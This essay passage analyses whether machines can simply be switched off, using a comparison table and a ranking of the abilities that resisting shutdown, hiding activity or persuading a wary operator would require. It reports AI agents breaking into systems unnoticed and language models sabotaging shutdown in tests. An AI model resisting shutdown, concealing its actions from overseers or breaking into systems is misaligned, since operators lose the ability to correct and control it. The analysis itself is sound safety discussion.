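| PR2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone with a working link | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Only after it lands |
| Reaper of September 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, over empty mountains |
| Conficker | No, by its author's design | Often not | Not always | No | Yes |
| Trading programs of May 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through an automatic pause | Yes for E-Minis, no for shares | For a few seconds |
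| Omohundro's chess robot | No | Perhaps not | Yes, if he still can | No, if it has time to spread | Yes |
| Superintelligence | No | Probably not | Perhaps not | Probably not | Depends on its work |
| AI agent of 2026 | Usually | Not always | Yes, in the known cases | Yes, as far as anyone has reported | Depends on its work |

Conficker gets a "no" in the first column because it disabled antivirus products, the closest thing its victims had to an off switch. The trading programs get a split answer about copies because the exchange could halt all E-Mini trading at once, but a seller of ordinary shares could keep selling in another market. The entries for the 2026 agent combine several cases. One agent's break-in went unnoticed for 54 days, some language models have sabotaged a shutdown in tests, and OpenAI has paused its own models at considerable expense.

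Only Rybka and PR2 get a "yes" to every question. The switch-off objection was therefore right about the real machines that most resembled Omohundro's example. The table also shows that a machine's skill had little to do with how hard it was to stop. Anyone could close Rybka with a click, even though it played chess far better than any person. Conficker had no intelligence, but it survived years of efforts to stop it.

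### How capable each reply needs the machine to be

The replies are ordered by how capable a machine must be for each to hold, starting with the least capable. Resistance and concealment appear separately, although both belong to the anticipation reply.

1. **Dependence.** The machine only has to do something that people need and can no longer do without it. The trading programs of 2010 were capable enough, and so is much simpler software.
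2. **Copies that people spread.** The program has to run on many computers, but a person can find the way in and write the code that carries it from one to the next. Conficker is the example.
3. **Resistance.** The machine has to plan, represent its own switch, and work out that someone's use of it would interfere with its goal. Of the machines people discussed in 2008, only imaginary ones could do this.
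4. **Concealment.** As well as all that, the machine has to predict what its operators will see and what they will conclude.
5. **Persuasion of a wary operator.** The machine has to find words that change a person's mind when he already suspects that it is trying to mislead him.

The table supports ranking dependence and copies low, but it gives no reason to rank one below the other. They are different ways a shutdown can fail even when the machine has no intelligence.

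Resistance is harder to place in the ranking, because a very simple program can resist being switched off if a person has planned its responses in advance. Conficker could not plan anything, but it interfered with antivirus software because its author had foreseen that people would try to remove it and had written countermeasures. A programmer can also plan for concealment, by making a program use so little of a computer's power that the owner notices nothing. Even a plea to stay on can be a recording. The upper part of the ranking therefore holds only for machines that work out these responses for themselves.

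The reply that a machine could have copies elsewhere would also move up the list if the machine had to spread on its own initiative. It would then need the skill to break into other computers and a reason to copy itself, which takes much the same planning as resisting shutdown. Omohundro assumes his robot has both. By 2026 some AI systems had shown much of the break-in skill in tests, but researchers had told them to use it.

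The order in which a model would become good at concealment and persuasion is the least certain part. Today's language models learned to argue fluently before they could carry out long tasks reliably. Concealment is a long task that one slip can ruin, so a model might become good at persuasion first. The AI systems that beat champion debaters in 2026 relied largely on the number of claims they made, which may not require much understanding of the listener. But those listeners had no reason to be wary, and the experiments did not measure how much harder a wary operator would be to persuade.

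The ranking assumes a careful operator, and concealment can be much easier if the operators aren't looking. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal did not need to predict what anyone would conclude from its records, because nobody read them.

### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to argue about a chess program as if it had the abilities of a superintelligence. Popular Science made this mistake as a joke, wondering whether to order a PR2 robot to clean a child's room or blow the robot up before it worked out time travel. Omohundro made it seriously when he expected the systems at the Memphis conference to come to behave like his robot "through the process of learning and self-improvement", since the chess program Rybka improved only when people rewrote it.

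Rajlich's readme describes how he compared two versions of the program's search. He had them play each other 350 times. The "very positional" version won by 193.5 points to 156.5, and he made it the default. The other version had scored 2.5% better in matches against a rival program, Shredder 9, and he invited volunteers to find out why. Rybka played the games, but Rajlich decided what counted as an improvement and what to change. The program never had a choice about its own future in which guarding a power supply could have been an option.

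The opposite mistake is to use a chess program's limits to dismiss a more general machine. The Utrecht blogger at Responsible Intelligent Systems came close to this. The blogger correctly showed that a chess program's goal means nothing off the board, then asked what the search space of human intelligence would be and doubted that the question made sense. The blogger thought a completely general search space would have to be infinite in many directions at once, including concepts, time and experiences, and could not see how any program would manage it.

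This is a serious objection to the idea that someone could turn a chess program into a general intelligence by giving it more to search. But a machine needs to consider only a few things to interfere with its switch, such as a door, a power supply and the person about to cut the power. In 2009, the PR2 robot was already choosing between doors and outlets in a real building. It did not consider the person, which may have been the hardest part to add, but that gap is much smaller than the one between a chess program and a mind that can think about anything.

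In 2009, a user could close Rybka, or any other chess program on sale, and see that it did not resist. But that did not hold for all later computer programs, as some language models sabotaged a shutdown in Palisade Research's 2025 tests.
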